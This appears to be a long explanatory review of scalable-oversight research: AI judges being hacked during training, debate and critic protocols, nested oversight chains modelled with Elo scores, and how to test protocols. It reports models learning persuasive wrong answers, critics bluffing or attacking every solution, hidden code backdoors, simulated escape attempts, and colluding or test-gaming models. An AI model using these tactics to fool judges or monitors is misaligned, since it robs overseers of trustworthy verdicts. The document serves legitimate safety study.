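A judge's error rate depends on the arguments it hears, and training changes those arguments. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's wrong answers are clumsy, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of these. The rest are polished, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of them. In a test on this fixed model, the judge accepts 14 per cent of wrong answers overall. Training then makes the model produce more of whatever the judge accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted rises to 50 per cent once half of them are polished, and to 90 per cent once all of them are, even though the judge hasn't changed. If the judge also accepts 90 per cent of right answers, the model gets as much reward on average for a polished wrong answer as for a right one.

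Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this drift with small models and school mathematics. Wang trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on the verdicts of a judge that did not change during training. Each judge's threshold was set so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers at the start. A judge of 7 billion parameters accepted 16 per cent of wrong answers before training and 47 per cent late in training. With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, that rate rose from 45 to 99 per cent, and the trained model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 9 per cent.

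In these runs, better judges were harder to fool, and within each model family the larger judge was harder to fool than the smaller one. But Wang tested only twelve combinations of model and judge, too few to establish whether this depends on the judge's own ability or on how much more able it is than the model being trained.

### How to recognise judge hacking

A rising reward is a good sign if accuracy rises too, but in judge hacking the judge's agreement with the truth falls as the reward rises. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient and counted a falling coefficient as hacking. The coefficient reflects errors both from accepting too much and from rejecting too much, which matters when a critic is doing the hacking.

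An extreme case comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A Qwen model wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them itself and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. If a is the model's accuracy, ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects, then

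acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)ρ⁺ − aρ⁻.

The difference can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time can deceive its judge about at most 10 per cent of its answers, but one that is right 20 per cent of the time can do so for up to 80 per cent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model was allowed to reason, the difference shrank to around ten percentage points. Judge hacking can increase the difference most on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to train on.

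Adding judges did not solve the problem, because the trained model's mistakes also fooled judges from other developers. Even in the most favourable of three runs, a panel of three that had to agree unanimously to accept an answer passed 55 per cent of the wrong ones, up from 44 per cent before training. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the model's, it accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when its instructions only told it to rework the problem.

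This remedy suits a judge who can solve the problem. On the questions the model had got wrong, Zhou's judge could find the right answer about 93 per cent of the time. A developer with a judge that capable has little need of scalable oversight. A judge who could solve only 30 per cent of the problems would reject most of the right answers as well. A weaker judge like this needs help from another strong model, which is the reason for trying debate.

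### Debaters trained on hidden stories

The first training experiments used the questions about short stories that the judge could not read. For the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to each question. Neither argument responded to the other. The reward for each argument was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer, so training the debater required no answer key.

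The judge was trained on the correct answers while the debater trained. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 per cent to 77.7 per cent. A judge given the same training but no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the gain didn't come from general knowledge of the stories.

The published figures compare versions of the judge, each averaged over the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so the improvement comes from training the judge. They are not evidence that training debaters helps judges, and Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The experiment also did not include consultancy for comparison.

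In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues compared training a model to debate with training one to act as a consultant. They kept the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, fixed and used its confidence in a speaker's side as the reward. The debater wrote two versions of a speech at each turn, and training pushed it towards the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The consultant trained in the same way but without an opponent.

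The debater and the consultant both learned to persuade the judge. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant rose from 36 to 50 per cent. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debater improved (p < 10⁻⁶), but its accuracy did not increase as the consultant improved.

Training also changed the debater's and the consultant's speeches in different ways. The debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant seems to have quoted less, though that change was barely significant, and its second speech almost entirely repeated quotations from its first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, its preferences among the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what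 the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge used to train them.

This is encouraging for debate, but the models still had to defend whichever answer the experimenter assigned. A developer needs to know whether training makes a model's own answers better, and an experiment with assigned answers can't show that.

### One solver, one critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested it on competition mathematics. Their model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem as Alice, then read her solution and wrote a short critique as Bob. A frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − r. For example, if six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

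In the one-player baseline, which is ordinary RLAIF, the same judge saw only Alice's solution. A third version rewarded her for matching the answer key and gave a rough upper bound on performance. The judge alone could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems. Before training, the model solved slightly fewer, but it soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

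| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67,

or about 45 per cent, of the distance between the judge's rewards and the true ones. That percentage is fragile, because the ceiling comes from a single run. Had that run peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37 per cent, and one point lower would have made it 57. The analysis puts the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the figure overconfident.

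More usefully, accuracy lasted when the model trained with a critic. It levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there, so the choice of when to stop mattered much less. The baseline scored 72.6 per cent only because someone used an answer key to find the right moment to stop training, and a developer without a key would have trained past that moment.

Without a critic, Alice's solutions came to rely on an authoritative tone, skipped steps and commentary unrelated to the mathematics. By 60 per cent of the way through training, one of these appeared in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the other habits.

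In theory, two debaters might keep cycling through strategies and never reach an equilibrium. To check for this, the researchers matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first, then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

### Keeping the critic from winning everything

Debate needed adjustment to work. In preliminary runs Bob had no length limit, and his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, probably because she had nothing to learn from. If the judge sides with Bob whatever Alice writes, her right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

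They therefore limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess, but let Bob reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limit also constrains honest critics. A critic can easily point out an arithmetic error in 50 words, but may not be able to explain why a proof's third case doesn't cover every possibility. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training with current models leads by default to hacking of the judge.

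They also cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable. This complicates the comparison with the baseline, because a model that changes more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, with or without an opponent. Using half of each batch to train Bob could also have slowed it. The higher peak and the cleaner solutions suggest that the critic did more than delay the hacking, but a one-player run at the lower rate would have been a useful check, and the researchers describe none.

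A rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the ordinary judge. Similarly, rebuttals had hardly changed the verdicts on Elasky and colleagues' untrained models. A rebuttal did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge stayed most reliable with both a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With both, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the ordinary judge with only a critique.

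The weakened judge, given both a critique and a rebuttal, agreed with the truth less from the start than the ordinary judge did with a critique alone, but its agreement declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level of agreement. This fits the experiments with random errors, in which a consistently mediocre judge slowed learning but did not reverse it.

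Under the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed and misrepresented what Alice had written, and Alice answered in her rebuttal with emphasis and accusations. The extra round did not make the exchange more honest, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

### What failed

Several methods that use fewer resources did no better than the baseline. One showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one. The model hacked this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Another made Alice write in short numbered steps that would be easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

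In preliminary debate runs, letting the judge declare a draw did not help, and neither did keeping the critic frozen while the solver trained. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train along with the solver. That conclusion is less certain because Kenton and colleagues also cite best-of-N trials, which choose among several drafts instead of training, and optimising the critic added little in those trials.

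They also gave Bob the answer key to find out what was limiting his performance. When rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. So the model could learn to recognise mistakes, but had difficulty getting a noisy or stubborn judge to accept its assessment. This may be one reason why debate stopped short of the ceiling.

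Instructions had little lasting effect. In one version, Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by late training, because every vote for Alice reduced his reward. In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame that instruction too, and with the ordinary judge her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This is a mild test, because a model instructed to be wrong differs from one protecting a goal of its own.

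In a run on a fifth of the training problems, judge hacking began sooner, and what the model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skills did. The researchers' explanation is that a judge's blind spots are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil the model's behaviour on many others.

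### A critic that learned to attack everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work in which another group trained debaters on mathematics and the judge fared much worse. A proposer solved a problem and a critic assessed the solution. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both roles. The judge was either the same model or a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

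With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose under every protocol, most with true labels, less with debate, and least with consultancy. With the stronger judge, the protocols barely differed. That judge could mark the solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

But in the longer debates, the weak judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first fifty steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh and emotive terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Sometimes the critic agreed at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

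A proposer can keep improving under a worsening judge as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones (a Youden's J above zero). Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 per cent of right solutions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and later only 30 and 10 per cent. The proposer now loses most debates, but a right solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. Learning continues, perhaps at half the strength, and would stop only if the critic drove the two acceptance rates to the same level. The rates apparently did converge in the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where accuracy collapsed.

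A developer who watched only the proposer's reward would have missed this kind of hacking. That reward goes up when the proposer fools the judge, but when the critic fools the judge, the critic's reward goes up and the proposer's goes down, as it would if the problems had become harder.

| | Kenton and colleagues | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | The harder levels of MATH, an older and easier set |
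| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, until a length limit weakened the model |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Visible critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Solver's accuracy under debate | Rose, then held | Rose |
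| Judge's agreement with the truth | Held much longer than without a critic | Fell |

The word limit is the most likely cause of the difference in the last row, because the Google DeepMind critic also took over when it had no limit. But the judges and problems also differed, and nobody has varied these features one at a time. The second experiment is weaker evidence, because its published curves come from one random seed and the researchers say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than for consultancy. Carro and colleagues take both experiments as a sign that debate is promising for training, though exploitation of the judge is still unsolved.

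### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that it mostly does not matter if Bob sometimes lies during training. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. Bob's job is to attack that answer as strongly as he can, and if he sometimes lies, Alice has to write solutions that survive lies as well. On this view, the protocol's strictness lowers reward somewhat but does no harm.

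That defence is reasonable for Alice's accuracy, but it fits poorly with the team's main reason for wanting debate. They fear that a model rewarded for getting around its supervision in training will become generally willing to do so. In their experiment, one set of weights plays both roles, and about half of each batch rewards that model for winning as Bob, even by bluffing. They did not test whether learning to bluff as Bob makes the model bluff as Alice or outside mathematics. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

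Theory also gives some reason to doubt that a purely hostile critic is always best. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which neither debater knows in advance what will convince the judge. It constructs cases in which two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn as much as possible about the judge's standards from its verdicts, instead of choosing them to win.

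The second result concerns a judge who sometimes errs. When a model learns from ordinary labels, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes. With debate, there are problems that a model could learn after d mistakes if the judge were perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d = 10 and the judge gives 20 wrong verdicts, the model makes on the order of 200 mistakes, compared with a few dozen under ordinary labels. These problems were constructed as worst cases and don't show that typical tasks behave this way, but they do show that the tolerance for random errors seen in ordinary training may not extend to debate.

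### Tasks without an answer key

Both experiments used mathematics, where the researchers could see the hacking happen, but debate training is meant for tasks where they could not, such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and the parts of a programming job that no test covers.

Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to resist there. In mathematics, a judge who doubts a step can often redo it, and whether the step is correct doesn't depend on who is judging. A judge of a research plan has neither advantage. If a critic calls the plan unrealistic, the judge may find the criticism equally convincing whether the critic is right or bluffing.

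Mathematics may have been unusually hard for debate in one respect, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. Even if Bob found a real gap in her argument, her answer could still be right, and the judge might have had to solve the problem to find out. Finding such a gap could count for more on a task where the reasoning itself is being judged, such as a safety analysis.

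On open-ended tasks, the judge may also fail to distinguish between answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports training runs with small models on medical and scientific questions. Depending on the set-up, response-level ties in the reward ran from 26 to 46 per cent. In 3 to 14 per cent of the groups, every answer got the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from. Having the judge write a critique before its verdict reduced ties with one judge but not with the other. Fewer ties would not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts, and these critiques came from the judge, not from an opponent.

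For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of ground truth. This would catch some hacking but probably miss some too. In Zhou's experiment, after a model learned to get wrong answers past a 4-billion-parameter judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge also accepted more of its wrong answers, 77 per cent compared with 57 per cent before training. A sample marked by experts and kept out of the training would be a safer check, but slow and expensive.

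When debate training begins also matters, because debate supplies an accurate reward only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of a model that already shared a hidden aim could agree to lose debates when losing served that aim, and the judge would see nothing unusual. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and assume that training starts from a model that is not yet inclined to collude.

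## Oversight in several steps across a large capability gap

A person supervising a far more capable system may be unable to tell a sound objection from a false one. Nested oversight is meant to cross this gap in stages. A trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger system counts as trusted and supervises the next, and so on up to the system the developer wants to use. An early version was recursive reward modelling, from 2018. *Confirmation bias* describes it as a method in which successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems.

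In nested oversight, each overseer directly examines a new model's work and is more capable than the overseer before it. This differs from asking one judge to check another's verdict on the same answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues formally that when each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, no later judge can have more information about the answer than the first.

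The developer has to decide how many steps to take. Each extra step narrows the gap that any one overseer faces, but it also adds a stage at which oversight can fail.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this choice. They had up to 14 language models play four games between an overseer and a model, or pair of models, under oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify and vote out one secret enemy. Debate takes its standard form, with the judge as the overseer. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a malicious flaw in a working program and the overseer inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides who won.

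Models played both roles in each game, and the researchers used the win rates to give each model two Elo scores, one as overseer and one as the overseen. They compared these scores with the models' general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models.

They expected skill at a game to follow a line with a floor and a ceiling:

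E(g) = E₁ + α[max(0, g − g₁) − max(0, g − g₂)].

Here g is general capability and E₁ is the score of a model too weak to play properly. Between g₁ and g₂, each further point of capability adds α points of skill, and above g₂ more capability adds none. The researchers checked this shape on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and scores were flat among the weakest models, then rose, then levelled off once the programs played the winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers kept the floor or the ceiling only where the data justified it.

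The table shows how the scores in each game changed with capability, and the estimated chance that a whole chain succeeds when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Each estimate uses the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | As general capability rises | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters' score stays flat | 51.7% |
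| Backdoor Code | Both roles improve, the overseen faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, the overseen hardly | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, at 51.7 per cent, and there is a good argument for using it. More capable debaters were no harder for the judge to deal with, presumably because any gain in persuasiveness goes to both sides. If that holds for much stronger models, a wide gap does the judge little harm. However, that figure is modest because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games. The judge also has one debater arguing for the truth, while in the other games the whole overseen side works against the overseer.

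Elasky and colleagues cite these figures as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the protocols tested. But each of the four games involved a different task. Nobody held a debate about whether a program contained a backdoor, so a developer can't use the figures to judge whether debate would find more backdoors than a single inspector.

### Smaller gaps, but more of them

The trade-off between few and many steps follows from the Elo formula. Let G be the total gap in general capability and n the number of equal steps. Let a be the overseer's advantage, in Elo points, over an equally capable overseen model. Assume both roles have a slope of one, so each point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role.

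At each step, the overseen model is G/n points more capable than its overseer, which reduces the overseer's advantage to a − G/n. The overseer then wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − G/n)/400)).

If each of n oversight steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ, because a failure at any step leaves an untrustworthy model overseeing the next one.

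The table illustrates this for a gap of 800 points, using unit slopes. The figures are not results from the paper. The best figure in each column is in bold.

| Steps | a = 600 | a = 200 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 3.1% | **1.0%** |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 66.3% | **6.7%** | 0.6% |
| 4 | **68.3%** | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 64.6% | 2.8% | 0.03% |

With a = 600, an overseer beats an equally capable model 97 per cent of the time. Across a single jump of 800 points, the overseer would be 200 points behind and win 24 per cent of the time. In four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91 per cent of the time, so the chance of winning at all four steps is 0.91⁴, or about 68 per cent. Adding a fifth step would raise the chance at each step only to 93 per cent, which doesn't quite make up for the extra step.

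With a = 0, the overseer has no advantage even against an equal, and splitting the gap makes things worse. One step succeeds once in 101 attempts. Two steps each succeed once in 11 attempts, so both succeed once in 121. A developer should not rely on either, since even the better option works only about 1 per cent of the time. Splitting lowers the chance of success for any gap. If q = 10^(G/(400n)), then one step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + qⁿ) and n steps with probability 1/(1 + q)ⁿ, and (1 + q)ⁿ is always larger than 1 + qⁿ when n is more than one.

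When the advantage is very large, failures are rare and the chance of at least one is roughly

n × 10^(−(a − G/n)/400).

This is smallest when n = G ln(10)/400, a limit that Engels and colleagues also derive. For G = 800, it gives 4.6 steps, each about 174 points wide. The answer does not depend on a, so a developer who is sure that the advantage is very large does not need its exact size to choose the number of steps.

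Even 68 per cent is far too low for a system that could do serious damage. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 a year. For a five-step chain across 800 points to succeed 99 per cent of the time, *a* would have to be about 1,240, meaning the overseer would lose to an equally capable model less than once in a thousand games. If each new generation of models needed its own chain, a developer with a 68 per cent chance each time would have less than an even chance of getting through two.

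### Measuring again at every level

No single number of steps works well for every task. Taking four steps instead of one nearly triples the chance of success when a is 600, but cuts it by two-thirds when a is 0.

Once a developer knows that the advantage is large, the exact number of steps matters little. At a = 600, any number from three to eight comes within four percentage points of the best success rate. A mistake about a matters more. Four steps succeed 68 per cent of the time if a is 600, but 52 per cent if it is 500. The two values are easy to confuse, because an overseer beats an equally capable opponent in 97 per cent of games at a = 600 and 95 per cent at a = 500. Over 50 games, the number that Engels and colleagues ran for each pair in Wargames, the difference is about one loss.

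The overseer's advantage can also change from step to step. Suppose that overseers gain only half a point of skill for each point of general capability, while the overseen gain a full point. An advantage that starts at 600 then falls to 300 by the last of four steps, and the overseer wins that step only 64 per cent of the time. The whole chain succeeds about 38 per cent of the time, but a developer who measured the advantage only at the start would have expected 68 per cent. In this case three steps are slightly better than four, with a success rate of 39 per cent.

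In Backdoor Code, overseers start with an advantage, but the overseen models improve faster. As the total gap widens, the best number of steps goes from one to two and then back to one. In the other three games, overseers improve faster, and the best number of steps keeps rising with the gap. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 ratings of debaters had already suggested that such rates of improvement differ between tasks, since better debaters helped the judge only when the article was hidden from the judge.

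All this is a strong reason to measure again whenever a new model takes over as overseer, and to plan only the next step in detail. The protocol may also need to change, because Elasky and colleagues' gains depended on the critic's advantage over the judge, and replacing either model can remove that advantage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends matched comparisons to find out whether oversight still works after a developer changes how the system improves itself.

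*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that continuously re-tunes oversight, making it stricter after each harmful outcome and relaxing it after safe ones. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. But the method depends on somebody noticing the harm, and an overseer that a stronger model has fooled will report none.

### Chains in training experiments

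Training experiments also suggest that the value of intermediate steps depends on the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by weaker ones. On chess puzzles, passing the supervision through two models of intermediate size clearly beat training the strong model directly on the weak model's labels. In preliminary tests, the same method brought only small gains on standard language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The paper's explanation, which fits the formula above, is that a wider gap between supervisor and student made supervision much less effective in chess but not on the other tasks.

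Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found the opposite result in mathematics. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters by reinforcement learning and used it to teach larger models, either directly or through a chain in which each student taught the next. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 77.7 per cent when taught directly and 76.8 per cent at the end of the longest chain. One intermediate teacher scored 53.0 per cent on the test, well above the original teacher's 39.8 per cent, but its student did slightly worse than one taught by the original teacher.

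Differences of about a point may be noise, but the extra steps brought no visible benefit. This result casts doubt on an assumption behind nested oversight, that a more capable intermediate model supervises better. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may lose some of what the first teacher could pass on.

None of these students was trying to evade its supervisor. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) came closer to testing evasion by measuring how often a strong model misbehaves in cases its weak supervisor doesn't know about. Adding an intermediate supervisor consistently lowered this rate, probably because the intermediate model knew about some of those cases. The final model was Mistral-7B, which is tiny by current standards, and the paper claims only that the method helps to some extent.

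### How far to trust the model

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. This assumption matters less than one might expect. If four steps each succeed 91 per cent of the time, the chance that all four succeed is between 64 per cent, if no two steps ever fail together, and 91 per cent, if all four always fail together. If the steps are independent, the chance is about 69 per cent.

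More seriously, the 91 per cent may not hold for a real chain. Engels and colleagues mostly paired models that had been trained separately. In nested oversight, each overseer has helped to shape the model above it, and the two may share blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine model judges mark answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that holds within a chain, overseers near the top would miss more than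 tests with unrelated models suggest.

The games are also rough stand-ins for real oversight. Playing at escape in a story is very different from escaping, and in Wargames another model judged the outcome. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect, so the steep slope reflects programming skill more than skill at deception. In the procedure as described, every program that reached the overseer contained a backdoor, so an overseer that flagged everything would always have won, even though it would be worthless in real use.

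The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data, since the models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, yet the overseers' estimated success rate at a 400-point gap is 10 per cent. That estimate extends the fitted lines without the ceiling that the researchers' own curve allows for. A blog post about the first version of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, said that success in these games fell quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In the later version, Debate levels off near 50 per cent. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the slopes may have changed since.

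Finally, the calculation assumes that winning the game makes the overseen model trustworthy. An overseer that finds a backdoor stops one attack but doesn't change the model that wrote it. Before that model can supervise anything, the developer has to use the overseer's verdicts to change it, for example by training on them, and the formula has no term for whether the training works. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass and become the next overseer, and it could then approve a stronger model with the same hidden aim. Re-measuring would not reveal this, because a dishonest overseer can play the test games as well as an honest one.

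## Choosing and tuning a protocol for a new task

A team with a new task can test the candidate protocols on a few hundred questions whose answers it already knows. Published results can't replace that test, because they depend heavily on the details of the set-up. In one experiment, a stronger judge removed most of debate's lead, and simpler instructions for the original judge removed about half of it. The team can start with the measurements that take the least work, which may be enough to choose a protocol without running a debate.

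1. Work out what the judge lacks. If it is a document, try giving the judge the document. If it is skill, look for a protocol that produces objections the judge can check.
2. Collect questions with trusted answers from the team's own work, and set some aside for a final test.
3. Measure how often the strong model is right, how well the judge marks its answers without help, and how well a critic marks them when its own opinion counts as the verdict.
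4. If the critic marks better than the judge, show the judge each answer with one critique.
5. Try rebuttals or a second advocate, and keep them only if the verdicts improve enough to justify the cost.
6. Count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately, and read a sample of each.
7. Repeat the measurements whenever the judge or the strong model changes.

Elasky and colleagues recommend much the same check before using debate, though their evidence comes from only five pairings.

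The judge working alone should get as much tuning as any other candidate. With the larger Qwen pair on code, the simpler instructions reduced the gain from a single critique from 18.5 points of macro-F1 to 10.1, and the stronger judge reduced it to 4.6. In both cases, the gain shrank because the unaided judge did better.

### Finding questions with known answers

A team that needs help judging answers may not know which ones are right. The standard solution is sandwiching, an idea from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra was interested in models that contain more information than their users have but don't reliably use it. GPT-3, for example, contained a great deal of information about illness and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to write like a random internet user.

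In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts use the model to do a task they can't do reliably by themselves. Experts, who can, don't help, but grade the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a far more capable system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants chatted with an AI assistant about exam questions from many subjects, or about QuALITY stories with a five-minute limit. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

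| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The figures cover four people per task, because the researchers excluded a fifth from each group who had scored too well unaided (84 or 89 per cent) to count as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which a real overseer could not do. Even at its highest level of confidence, the group's combined vote was wrong on 19 per cent of the exam questions and 12 per cent of the story questions.

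To compare protocols, a team can keep this design and replace the free conversation with each candidate in turn. The judges can be people or a weak model. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that if everyone available knows too much, the team could give capable people too little time or withhold a relevant fact from them. These methods mostly create an information gap, so they suit tasks where the real judge will have one.

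The labels need checking too. In one BigCodeBench task, a program had to return a value for each day of a period, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten values, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Faults like this distort an evaluation of debate more than an evaluation of an unaided judge, because a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that a correct program will fail a broken test.

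Debates can also help to find these faults. Elasky and colleagues had other models read the transcripts and flag suspicious tasks, and these models caught nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. An expert should recheck the questions where the strong models' answers differ from the label, along with some where they match. If the expert rechecks only those that differ, every correction will move a label towards the models' answers.

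### How many questions

Suppose one protocol is right 70 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent. If each runs on its own set of questions, the number needed per protocol is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, n is about 1,250. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per protocol for each task in 2024. With that many, the 95 per cent margin on the difference would be about 11 points either way in an unpaired comparison.

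Running both protocols on the same questions usually takes far fewer, because only the questions on which one verdict is right and the other wrong distinguish the protocols. Let D be the share of such questions and d the difference in accuracy. Then

n ≈ 7.84 × (D − d²) / d².

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, D would be 40 per cent in this example, and the team would again need about 1,250 questions. It would need about 620 if D were 20 per cent, and about 310 if D were 10 per cent.

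How many questions pairing saves depends on the task. In Elasky and colleagues' code experiments with the larger Qwen pair, adding the proposer's defence changed 11.6 per cent of verdicts. At that rate, detecting a five-point difference would take about 360 questions. With Opus on puzzles, the defence changed 35.3 per cent of verdicts, so the same test would take about 1,100 questions.

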